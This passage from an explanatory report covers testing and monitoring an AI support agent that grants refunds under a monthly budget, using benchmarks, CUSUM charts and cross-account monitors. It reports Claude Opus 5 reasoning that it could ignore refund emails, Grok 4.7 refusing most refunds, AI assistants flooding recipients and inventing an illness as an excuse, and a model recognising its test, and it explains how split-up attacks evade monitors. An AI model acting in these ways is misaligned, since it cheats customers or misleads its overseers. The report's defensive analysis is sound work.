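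Providers can also make each answer less useful for training. Claude now gives every customer a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This reduces what each answer reveals, as noise does in differential privacy. But the operator of a private database can tell everyone how large the errors are, whereas a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it. For a shop's support agent, an open refusal is better, because a subtly wrong answer might concern a refund or a delivery date.

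## Testing the agent against a crowd before release

A ledger can keep the fictional retailer's agent within $12,000 a month, but it can't ensure that the money goes to the right customers. To check whether it does before release, the retailer has to test the agent on a whole month of customers, because scores from single conversations can make the agent look better or worse than it is.

An agent that follows its rules in 99% of 20,000 conversations breaks them in 200. If each breach is a wrong $15 credit, that costs the retailer $3,000, which it might accept. But the 99% score includes many customers who never ask for a credit. In an ordinary month, only 300 opportunists ask without a valid reason, and an agent that wrongly credited 200 of them would still score 99%, despite granting two-thirds of the requests it should have refused.

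In the month of the forum tip, the agent scores 100% and spends three times its budget. An agent that broke the rule by refusing half of the 2,400 credible complaints would score 94% and spend $18,000.

### What existing tests measure

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested has a written policy and tools that can change a shop's or an airline's database. Each of the 165 tasks has only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches that outcome and whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know.

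The benchmark also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the agent must have handled some tasks almost perfectly and failed often at others.

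This score helps judge the risk from persistent customers. If the agent should refuse a request, 1 − pass^k is the chance that it makes at least one mistake when a customer asks *k* times. Unlike the formula based on an average error rate, it doesn't overstate that risk. But the attempts don't affect one another, so 2,400 correct credits would count as 2,400 successes.

Later versions still judge one conversation at a time. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) explains that τ²-bench lets the customer take actions too, for example during telecom support. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the benchmark's score as the share of conversations that end with the customer's request fully satisfied. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build a customer-facing agent, but evaluation ends when they submit it, before it handles any live traffic.

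*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* has six tasks about refunds, credits and orders. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs of these tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 had violations in 12 of 18. Several tasks in the wider benchmark have a "safe twin", a similar request that the agent should grant, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. The benchmark also checks whether the agent completes the task. Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations overall, but it completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly. The software blocks every change an agent attempts, so each run starts with the same data and refunds and credits can't add up over time.

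Two other tests resemble the retailer's problem even less. Zhang scores only the first reply to a manipulative message. The multi-user tests by Yang and colleagues cover conflicting instructions, access to confidential data and meeting scheduling.

### Can a final bank balance reveal an overrun?

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds up results over time. An agent starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year and receives occasional demands for refunds. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) also counted unsold stock and cash still in the machine. GPT-6 Astra leads the newer version with about $15,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

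Overspending on refunds would lower the balance, but probably too little to notice. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 over six runs of a competitive version, or about $109 a run. Tripling that would cost another $218 a run. The same model's balance in the ordinary version averaged $9,619, with a stated uncertainty of plus or minus $1,338.

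The score can also reward an agent for refusing valid claims. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over its six competitive runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and still beat Claude Opus 5.5 by about $1,300. But an agent doesn't need to refuse claims to score well, since GPT-5.6 Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5 and won.

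Other business simulations have similar gaps. *AutoVend* (2026) puts an agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 days and scores its net assets, but its list of costs doesn't include refunds. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* compares the profits of AI-run businesses that serve real customers. The businesses on its front page in December 2026 had between zero and four sales each.

| Test | What it scores | Would it reveal an overrun? |
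|---|---|---|
| τ-bench and τ²-bench | The result of each conversation | No |
| The enterprise benchmark | Violations and correct work in each run | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Final bank balance | Only if it was very large, and without showing the cause |
| *AutoVend* | Net assets | No, because refunds are not a listed cost |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Profit from real customers | Possibly, but it has had too few sales |

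None of these tests measures the total an agent grants across many customers, so an operator that relies on them has to build that test itself.

### A limit that a program can check

Testers cannot tell whether an agent has followed an instruction to keep credits at a sensible level. The retailer could instead write a rule that states the period, the amount and what counts toward it: "In each calendar month, the credits, refunds, waived fees and free replacements that the agent grants or promises, apart from those the law requires, total no more than $12,000." The rule includes promises because the retailer may have to honour them.

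A second rule could require the agent to make the same decision on complaints with the same grounds and evidence, regardless of the date or what other customers received. The test should measure how often the agent breaks this rule because the money has run out.

The retailer should settle these definitions before it sees any results. The enterprise benchmark gained some of its grading rules after its first results. Under those rules, 33 more runs counted as violations, and Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate rose from 17% to 22%. The new rules may well have been right, but an operator that wants to release its agent on Monday will be tempted to choose lenient ones if it has already seen the results.

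The test can then report six measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Total cost | The value of everything the agent granted or promised in the month |
| Overrun probability | The share of simulated months in which the total passed the limit |
| Wrong grants | The share of invalid claims that the agent granted |
| Wrong refusals | The share of valid claims that the agent refused |
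| Unequal treatment | The gap between the highest and lowest grant rates for identical claims made at different times or in different tones |
| Time to the limit | The number of days before the total passed the limit |

Wrong grants and wrong refusals are easier to measure in a simulation than in a real shop, because whoever wrote the test knows which mugs arrived cracked. The measurement only works if every claim has a clear right answer. *J-tau* (2026) points out that τ-bench, even after revisions, contains tasks that no agent can solve or that have no single correct result.

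To measure unequal treatment, the retailer can insert the same late-parcel complaint on the 2nd, 15th and 28th of the month, once from a polite customer and once from an angry one. When measuring how long the agent takes to pass the limit, the retailer should record any month that stays within it as "more than 30 days". Leaving those months out would make the agent seem to overspend sooner than it does.

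It takes many simulated months to estimate a small overrun probability. If 20 months pass without an overrun, the true probability could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 months without an overrun. The ledger guarantees the total with much less work, so the simulation is more useful for finding out who gets the money.

### A month of simulated customers

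The retailer should fix the make-up of the crowd in advance so that it can test different versions of the agent on the same customers.

| Group | People | Conversations | Is the claim valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest complainants | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| Opportunists | 300 | 300 | No |
| People with linked accounts | 5, with 40 accounts each | 200 | No |
| Persistent customers | 60 | Up to 300 | Yes for half of them |
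| Customers who don't ask for a concession | 18,700 | 18,700 | No claim |

Each simulated customer needs a file with the true facts, the story they will tell and the point at which they give up. The retailer also needs matching records for the agent to look up. If the agent shares notes between sessions, the 18,700 other conversations matter too, because a false rule can come from any of them. Without shared notes, the retailer can leave most of them out and save money.

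The proportions are assumptions, so the test can show what would happen if 300 or 1,900 customers cheated, but not how many real customers would. The retailer should therefore simulate at least one ordinary month and one month with a forum tip.

Some of the persistent customers should be AI assistants acting for a person. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) asked six assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline. Their emails went to simulated recipients. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late request. A test whose persistent customers all stop after five polite attempts would miss this kind of pressure.

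### The same requests in two arms

To find out what accumulation adds, the retailer can run the same crowd twice. In one run, a fresh agent with an empty memory and a full budget handles each conversation. In the other, a single deployment handles every conversation in order, with the shared memory and budget it would have after release. Customers have the same facts and opening messages in both runs, though the conversations may then diverge. The precedent study by Tian and colleagues uses paired queues on the same principle, at a smaller scale.

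The difference between the arms is the effect of accumulation, but it combines two effects that can partly cancel out. Shared memory may make the agent more generous, while a shrinking budget forces it to refuse. To separate these effects, the retailer should run the shared arm once with a ledger that only counts and once with a ledger that blocks.

The crowd above has 530 valid and 530 invalid claims, counting a persistent customer's repeated requests as one claim. The results below are hypothetical.

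| Result | Fresh agents | Shared, ledger only counts | Shared, ledger blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits for valid claims | 477 | 500 | 444 |
| Credits for invalid claims | 159 | 400 | 356 |
| Valid claims refused | 53 | 30 | 86 |
| Total cost | $9,540 | $13,500 | $12,000 |

In the middle column, shared memory added 264 credits, of which 241 went to invalid claims. The ledger then removed 100 credits, 56 of which would have gone to customers with valid complaints. This left the agent exactly on budget, so a retailer that looked only at the last column could miss both problems. In this case, the retailer should fix the agent's memory before considering a larger budget.

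### Larger crowds and shared tips

The retailer should repeat the test with crowds of perhaps 500, 2,000 and 20,000 conversations, keeping the proportions the same and the ledger set only to count. If conversations don't affect each other, the cost per conversation should stay about the same. A cost per conversation that rises with crowd size suggests that the agent's memory is making it more generous. A test with a small crowd can miss this, because an agent may behave well until its notes contain several hundred credits.

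Customers can also carry information between sessions, even if the agent can't. In one version of the test, customers know nothing about each other, and in another, each sees a forum page with recent credits and the wording that worked. Running both versions with and without shared memory for the agent separates the effect of customers' tips from the effect of the agent's own notes.

If the forum page shows the credits granted so far in the same run, a more generous agent will attract more requests, and the two arms will no longer face the same crowd. The retailer should show the same prepared page in both arms to isolate the effect of memory, and use the live page to estimate the full cost of a tip.

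A live page can start a feedback loop. Suppose each credit leads to *r* further requests on average and the agent grants a share *p* of them. Each credit then produces *rp* more, and *G* original credits grow to

*G* / (1 − *rp*)

as long as *rp* is below 1. With 800 original credits, *r* = 0.5 and an agent that grants every request, the total is 1,600 credits, or $24,000. If the agent refuses four-fifths of the extra requests, the total is only 889. Better checks therefore save money twice, because each credit the agent refuses also fails to attract new claims. If *rp* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the forum runs out of interested readers or the retailer runs out of money.

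### Why 2,000 conversations may count as 336

Conversations that share a memory are not independent. One bad note in that memory can affect the next 50 decisions, so 100 conversations with the same deployment provide less information than 100 separate trials.

Suppose the retailer runs the shared arm in cohorts of *m* conversations and starts a new deployment for each cohort. Let each decision have variance σ², and let any two decisions in a cohort have correlation ρ. The variance of the cohort's total is then *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². For independent decisions it would be just *m*σ², so correlation multiplies it by

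1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. With 100 conversations in a cohort and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. Twenty such cohorts contain 2,000 conversations but provide only as much information as about 336 independent ones.

This makes the results much less precise. If the agent grants credits in 12% of the 2,000 conversations, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the correlation is ignored. Over a month of 20,000 conversations, the estimated total of credits granted could be off by about $10,400 in either direction, rather than $4,300.

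Making the cohorts longer barely helps, because a cohort of any length can't carry more information than 1/ρ independent conversations, which is 20 here. Dividing the same 2,000 conversations into 200 cohorts of ten would give as much information as about 1,379 independent conversations. But a cohort of ten can't show how the agent behaves after its hundredth credit, so the retailer needs some long runs and as many separate deployments as it can run.

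The correlation of 0.05 is an example, and the retailer can estimate the real one by comparing cohorts. If decisions were independent, grant rates in cohorts of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points around an average of 12%. A standard deviation of 7.9 points would mean a design effect of about 6. To compare the two arms, the retailer should subtract each cohort's cost with fresh agents from its cost with the shared deployment, and analyse the 20 differences instead of 2,000 separate decisions.

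Repeating the same script causes a similar problem, even with fresh agents. GPT-6 Astra's 18 clean runs on refunds and orders came from six tasks, each run three times. If an agent always behaved the same way on the same task, those 18 runs would provide no more information than six.

Correlation also matters after release. If every pair of the 20,000 conversations in an ordinary month had a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 28 credits to about 877, worth more than $13,000. The correlation would probably be weaker between conversations in the first week and those in the last, because staff correct the agent's notes and new notes replace old ones. Still, an operator that gives its agent a shared memory should expect much less predictable bills.

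### Simulated customers are too cooperative

A crowd test is affordable because language models can play the customers, but the models don't behave much like real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). They then had 31 language models play the same roles with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

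The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while people gave them gradually. When something went wrong, simulators were less likely than people to accuse the agent.

For the retailer, this probably means that a simulation underestimates wrong grants. If a customer supplies an order number, the agent can easily check the delivery record, but if the customer writes only "it came late, what can you do?", the agent has to ask or guess. A polite crowd also won't test how the agent copes with aggressive customers like those in Ng and colleagues' study. But the evidence is indirect, because the people in Zhou and colleagues' study played assigned roles with no refund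 of their own at stake, and the researchers measured completed tasks, not money given away. A real opportunist might behave differently from both groups.

Better simulators are hard to make. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. When they told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a set of 50 tasks. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* mentions τ-Trait, a version of τ-bench that varies traits such as impatience. Using several kinds of simulated customer makes a result less likely to depend on one model's behavior, although they may all share the same faults.

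Customers' ratings can't replace a check against the rules, because a customer who receives an undeserved $15 will rate the conversation a success. People in the study considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful. Some of them may have been right, since the check accepts only one outcome.

The simulation may be more realistic than a test with people when customers have an AI assistant handle their complaints, because the retailer can include the assistants those customers use in its simulated crowd.

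The agent may also be stricter or kinder than usual if it recognises the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper about it. It took customers' complaints for exam questions. The retailer can reduce the risk by using realistic order records and ordinary, messy complaints. It should also search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test and compare those conversations with the rest.

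### What a live crowd adds

Real people try things that the author of a simulation did not think of. For example, one of the journalists who tested Andon Labs' agent Vendo had Claude write the fake hotel letter, according to Fortune (2026). People also talk to each other and may adapt a trick as they pass it on.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If people and simulators rank two versions of an agent in the same order, an operator can rely more on the cheaper simulator test to choose between them. When improving the simulator, the operator should set aside some of the human conversations, so that it can check the improved version against conversations the simulator has not copied.

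The retailer could recruit 200 testers, give half of them valid claims and half invalid ones, and let them keep any $15 credit they obtain. This gives them a reason to try and costs at most $3,000 in credits if each tester can receive only one. Half of the testers could share what works in ten group chats of ten people each. This would be more informative than one chat of 100, where everyone might copy the same lucky trick.

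After that, the retailer could send 5% of its real traffic to the new agent, with the ledger blocking anything over $600 a month. At the usual rate, about 40 of those 1,000 conversations would end in a credit. A rate three times as high would use up the $600, a small loss, in about ten days. This trial would involve customers with real motives, but it would reveal little about the effect of a popular forum tip, because only about one in twenty people who tried it would reach the new agent.

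## Watching live traffic for rising totals and linked accounts

The retailer can't predict from a short trial when somebody will post a tip, so it has to keep watching after release. The daily total is the easiest thing to watch because the ledger already records every request. If the total rises, the retailer needs to find out why, and whether the requests are connected.

### Adding up small excesses

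In an ordinary month the agent grants 800 credits, or 26.7 a day, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the daily average rises to 36.7, the increase costs the retailer an extra $4,500 a month, but many individual days still look normal.

A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") detects such a rise by adding up the daily excesses. E. S. Page of Cambridge University introduced the method in 1954 for industrial inspection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies it to machine learning, gives this formula for an upward shift:

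*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *μ* − *k*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the day's count, *μ* is the expected count and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum *S* can't fall below zero, so a quiet week doesn't hide a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold *h*.

In this invented example, the retailer sets an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 25. Each day, it subtracts 31.7 from that day's count and adds the result to the running sum. The rise begins on day 4.

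| Day | Credits | Credits minus 31.7 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | −7.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 28 | −3.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 40 | 8.3 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 33 | 1.3 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 39 | 7.3 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 37 | 5.3 | 25.5 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the fifth day of the rise, after about 50 extra credits worth $750. A simple daily limit of 42, three standard deviations above the average, would not have triggered an alarm on any of the five days.

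Lowering the allowance and threshold triggers the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. The 2024 paper describes an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of four as common choices. The table compares the options for a rise to 36.7 a day. The figures are approximate and assume that customers complain independently.

| Method | Average time to an alarm | Average time between false alarms |
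|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, allowance 5, threshold 25 | 5 to 6 days | Decades |
| CUSUM, allowance 2.6, threshold 21 | 3 to 4 days | 9 months |
| Daily limit of 42 | 6 days | 15 months |

The faster chart is probably the better choice. A two-day delay costs the retailer about $300, while a false alarm every nine months takes an employee about an hour to check. If the agent's decisions affect one another through a shared memory, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows.

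The chart should count requests as well as grants. After the forum tip, customers ask for 80 credits a day, and the chart raises an alarm on the first day. But once the shared budget is empty, the ledger approves only about 27 a day, so a chart of grants alone would fall back towards zero while customers were still asking for three times the usual number of credits.

### Slow growth and busy seasons

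A rise smaller than the allowance can go unnoticed for a long time. If the agent grants four extra credits a day, the slower chart will take about ten weeks on average to raise an alarm, and only a run of unusually busy days will trigger it. By then the extra credits will have cost about $4,200.

The operator usually sets *k* to half the rise they want to catch, such as the rise from 26.7 to 36.7. *Early detection of influenza outbreaks*, a study of health monitoring in Washington, DC, notes that this rule assumes a single jump. For an outbreak that grows over time, the standard theory gives no best value of *k*, so the operator has to find one by trying several on real data. A tip that spreads gradually through a forum is more like a growing outbreak than a single jump.

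Gradual growth is especially hard to detect if the expected count comes from recent data. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* describes disease-monitoring methods that use an average of seven recent days, in some cases leaving out the latest two. If the retailer uses such an average and the daily count grows by one credit every week, each day is only slightly above the average, so the growth never exceeds the allowance. After a year, the agent would be granting about 79 credits a day, nearly as many as after the tip.

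The retailer can avoid this by running a second chart whose expected count is based on its budget and changes only when a person changes it. With the slower settings, that chart would detect the same growth early in the eighth week, after about $3,200 of extra credits.

A fixed count has the opposite problem in a busy season, when it raises false alarms. If conversations rise by half in December, the same honest behaviour produces 40 credits a day and the sum reaches 25 in three days. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* measured this in a simulation. Standard charts designed to run for 400 observations between false alarms ran for only 100 to 197 on seasonal data, while charts that adjusted the expected count for the season stayed close to 400.

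The retailer could set the expected count at 4% of each day's conversations, or 40 credits on a December day with 1,000 conversations. It should also allow for the day of the week. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system*, which describes the monitoring of emergency departments in New South Wales, reports that a simple count method gave false alarms just because some weekdays are busier. Comparing each day with the same day a week earlier helped, but early on, when the system had little past data, it missed outbreaks of diarrhoea and whooping cough.

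These adjustments help show whether customers or the agent are behaving differently. The retailer still needs the fixed chart to see that December will cost $18,000, because the adjustments don't reduce that cost.

### Checking grants by the reason given

An alarm shows that requests have risen but not why. Since the ledger records a reason for every credit, an employee can start by checking which reason has become more common. Suppose customers usually receive 20 credits a day for late parcels and 7 for everything else. On the first day after the tip, they receive 73 for late parcels and still 7 for everything else.

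The employee then picks 30 of the 73 late-parcel claims at random and looks up the deliveries. If 24 of the parcels arrived on time, the cause is probably a tip. If 27 were late, the courier has probably failed. A sample of 30 has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The retailer should also audit grants in months without an alarm, because a steady total can contain many wrong grants. A random sample would include few credits with unusual reasons, so sampling a fixed number for each reason is better. In this invented audit, an employee checks 20 credits for each reason.

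| Reason | Credits in the month | Wrong in a sample of 20 | Estimated wrong credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 600 | 6 | 180 |
| Missing item | 150 | 12 | 90 |
| Anything else | 50 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 800 | 30 of 60 | 300 |

Half the sampled credits were wrong, but the estimate for the whole month is 300 credits out of 800, or 37.5%. The retailer has to weight each result by the number of credits with that reason, or the rare reasons will count for too much. With only 20 cases per reason, the estimates are rough, but they show where better checks would help most.

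When a customer claims a mug was cracked, the employee can only look for signs such as the same photograph in several claims. If damage claims rise soon after the agent starts checking delivery dates, some opportunists have probably changed their story. The employee should also check a sample of refusals, because auditing only the grants will push the agent towards refusing more, whether or not the refusals are right.

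### Are the requests connected?

Forty complaints with the same wording could come from forty customers or from one person with forty accounts. A standard monitor, usually a language model that reads one conversation and rates how suspicious it is, can't tell which. A *stateful monitor* judges a request together with related requests from other sessions or accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one to catch cyberattacks that somebody has split into ordinary-looking tasks and spread over many accounts. It handles each request in four steps:

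1. A standard monitor gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. It then allows or refuses the request.

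Comparing a request with a limited number of cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

The researchers hid the attacks in traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

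| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |

With looser settings and 100 times as much benign traffic, the stateful monitor caught 85% of campaigns and refused 4.3% of benign conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.0% of benign conversations to catch as many campaigns. On the paper's measure of delay, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before the stateful monitor caught them, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68% of campaigns.

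Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the monitors refused different shares of benign conversations in the two conditions, but it does suggest that connected requests are harder to find when there is more ordinary traffic. Every monitor in these tests ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, so a newer model might do better.

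A retailer would also need to know how much of a campaign the monitor stops. If the monitor first refuses a claim at the 26th of 40 false claims, the campaign counts as caught, but the person has already collected 25 credits worth $375.

Over two months, six testers tried to defeat the monitor, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide some activity. The exercise also revealed that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false alarms about innocent users. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the second model only the most suspicious examples.

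### How much history should a monitor read?

With a long context window, one model could read everything that all the customers wrote, which would be a simpler design. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of 26 attacks spread over several sessions, 14 sets of plainly harmless sessions and 14 sets that are harmless but look suspicious. In one kind of suspicious-looking case, a user makes a long series of ordinary approval requests and then asks the agent to "also approve" something that the rules allow. In the other, two agents each receive half of a harmless instruction.

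Azarafrooz had the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each session separately, the full log at once, or a memory of at most 50 entries that a ranking program had selected as the most informative. In the harder of the benchmark's two versions, many of the attack sessions look harmless when read alone.

| What the model read | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, harder version | False alarms on suspicious-looking cases |
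|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A 50-entry memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The full log never took up more than 15% of the model's context window, so the model had all the evidence but still missed half the attacks in the harder version. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, where a few important messages lose their influence among many ordinary ones. The 50-entry memory also missed some attacks, but it held up best and gave the fewest false alarms.

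The benchmark is too small to settle which design is best. The difference between seven false alarms and three could easily be chance, and Azarafrooz says most of the confidence intervals overlap. All the tests used one family of models with first-draft prompts.

The memory gave priority to surprising messages, which might also work badly for a retailer, because the 200th complaint about a late parcel isn't surprising. The retailer would do better to keep a count of each type of complaint, with a few examples.

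### Following shared details between accounts

Accounts can also be connected by what they share, such as a payment card. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of evidence to detect attacks based on 24 real cyber campaigns. Its detector builds a graph of tool calls and links those that belong to the same session, pass data to one another, have similar contents or mention the same file, web address or computer. It then groups linked calls into chains and scores each chain by its most suspicious call.

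A shared detail is weaker evidence if many people share it, so the detector gives common details less weight. The retailer could do the same with accounts, for example by weighting each detail as one divided by the number of accounts that share it. A card used by four accounts would then have a weight of 0.25, and a parcel locker used by 200 would have 0.005. The retailer could treat accounts as connected if they share a rare detail or several common ones. A family with one card would still look like a single person with several accounts.

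Four kinds of graph model had overall F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of attack events a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Three conventional classifiers scored 0.88 to 0.91, so an operator might get much of the benefit from a simpler system.

The best graph model's scores on individual campaigns ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, a spread hidden by the overall scores. Mehta and colleagues attribute the lowest scores to campaigns with very few examples. A language model also wrote all the benign data. In an early version, none of the benign sessions were linked, so they were almost trivially easy to tell from the attacks. The researchers then matched the benign data to the attacks on several features, such as the number of linked sessions, but the detector may still have learned differences that real traffic wouldn't have.

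### Alarms at the wrong time

A monitor can recognise misuse but still raise the alarm at an unhelpful moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In some, a user split a harmful task into small requests, and in others, a tool returned text containing malicious instructions. The monitors read one transcript at a time, so the results don't cover linked accounts.

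The researchers measured how often each monitor gave a harmful transcript a higher score than a benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on malicious instructions. A monitor that judged what the conversation was about did just as well on split tasks but reached only 0.52 on malicious instructions.

The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. The researchers gave credit only if the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. With false alarms limited to 10% of benign transcripts, the best monitor did this for only half of the split tasks. Most of the other alarms came too early, often when the agent had done only harmless preparation.

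The monitors also raised alarms about requests that the agent had refused. On most models, even the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts of refused requests. An alarm about a refused credit wastes an employee's time unless it helps identify a wider pattern. The retailer's monitor should therefore start from the grants in the ledger and treat the customer's words as supporting evidence.

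### Honest customers also look alike

These studies mostly concern cyberattacks and data theft, where the combined act is forbidden, so a monitor that links the requests has good grounds to refuse. But forty valid complaints about late parcels point to a courier failure, and the retailer may want to pay every one. CSTM-Bench includes a customer support agent, but its rules forbid things like sharing passwords and don't mention credits.

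The monitor built by Brown and colleagues treats similar harmful steps in different sessions as strong evidence of misuse. A shop that applied the same principle to complaints would suspect honest customers because their complaints are similar. Their messages may also be nearly identical, especially if many of them ask the same AI assistant to write the complaint.

Similar wording is therefore a reason to look at other evidence. It is more useful to check whether the accounts share rare details and whether the retailer's records contradict the account holders' claims.

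| | Records support the claims | Records contradict the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share rare details | Probably a household or one customer with several accounts. Pay, but count the accounts together. | Possibly one person making false claims. A person should review them. |
| Accounts share nothing unusual | Probably a courier or warehouse failure. Pay, and consider raising the limit. | Probably a tip. Check every similar claim before paying. |

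This doesn't resolve claims that nobody can check, such as reports of cracked mugs. For those, the retailer may know only that several accounts share a card, which is weak grounds for an accusation. None of these studies measured how well a monitor separates linked accounts from honest customers with the same complaint. The retailer can measure this on its simulated crowd, where it knows who controls each account.

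### What a false accusation costs

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag more honest customers than fraudsters. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 20,000 monthly conversations come from linked accounts, and a detector flags two-thirds of these and 1.5% of the rest. The 1.5% is about the stateful monitor's false-alarm rate in its stricter test.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
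| Linked accounts | 200 | 133 |
| Everyone else | 19,800 | 297 |

About 69% of the 430 flagged customers, or 297, have no linked accounts. Blocking all 430 would save the retailer about $2,000 in false claims. If an honest customer's future business is worth $40, as in the earlier calculation, those 297 are worth nearly $12,000 in total. Blocking would cost more than it saved if more than about one in six of them left.

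The retailer can reduce the damage by examining only people who ask for a credit. At the same rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 8 of the 500 honest complainants. The rate would probably be higher in this group, because these customers most resemble the fraudsters. At 10%, the detector would wrongly flag 50 people, whose future business is worth as much as the detector saves.

A customer whose lamp really did arrive broken is harmed again if the shop treats them as a thief, and the harm isn't only financial. People who share an address or a card, such as students in one building or a carer who orders for several relatives, are more likely to be treated this way than people who live alone.

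### Watching without reading everything

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical question. A stateful monitor is more intrusive than most because it keeps and compares information from many people's conversations. The system uses embeddings to find people who wrote similar things, so an embedding isn't anonymous just because it is a list of numbers.

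The retailer can do much of this monitoring without reading any messages. The CUSUM chart needs only daily counts, and the search for linked accounts can use the scrambled card codes in the ledger. An employee needs to read conversations only when those checks find a suspicious group, and even then a sample may be enough. This will miss some groups whose only link is their wording, which seems acceptable when each credit is worth $15.

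Customers should be able to find out that the retailer compares claims across accounts. The retailer can explain this in its refund policy without publishing the exact thresholds. It should also avoid using the data for anything else, such as deciding which customers see higher prices.

### From tighter limits to human review

If the retailer has only a weak suspicion, it should take only measures that an innocent customer would hardly notice. It can take stronger steps as the evidence improves.

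| Evidence | Response | Effect on an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
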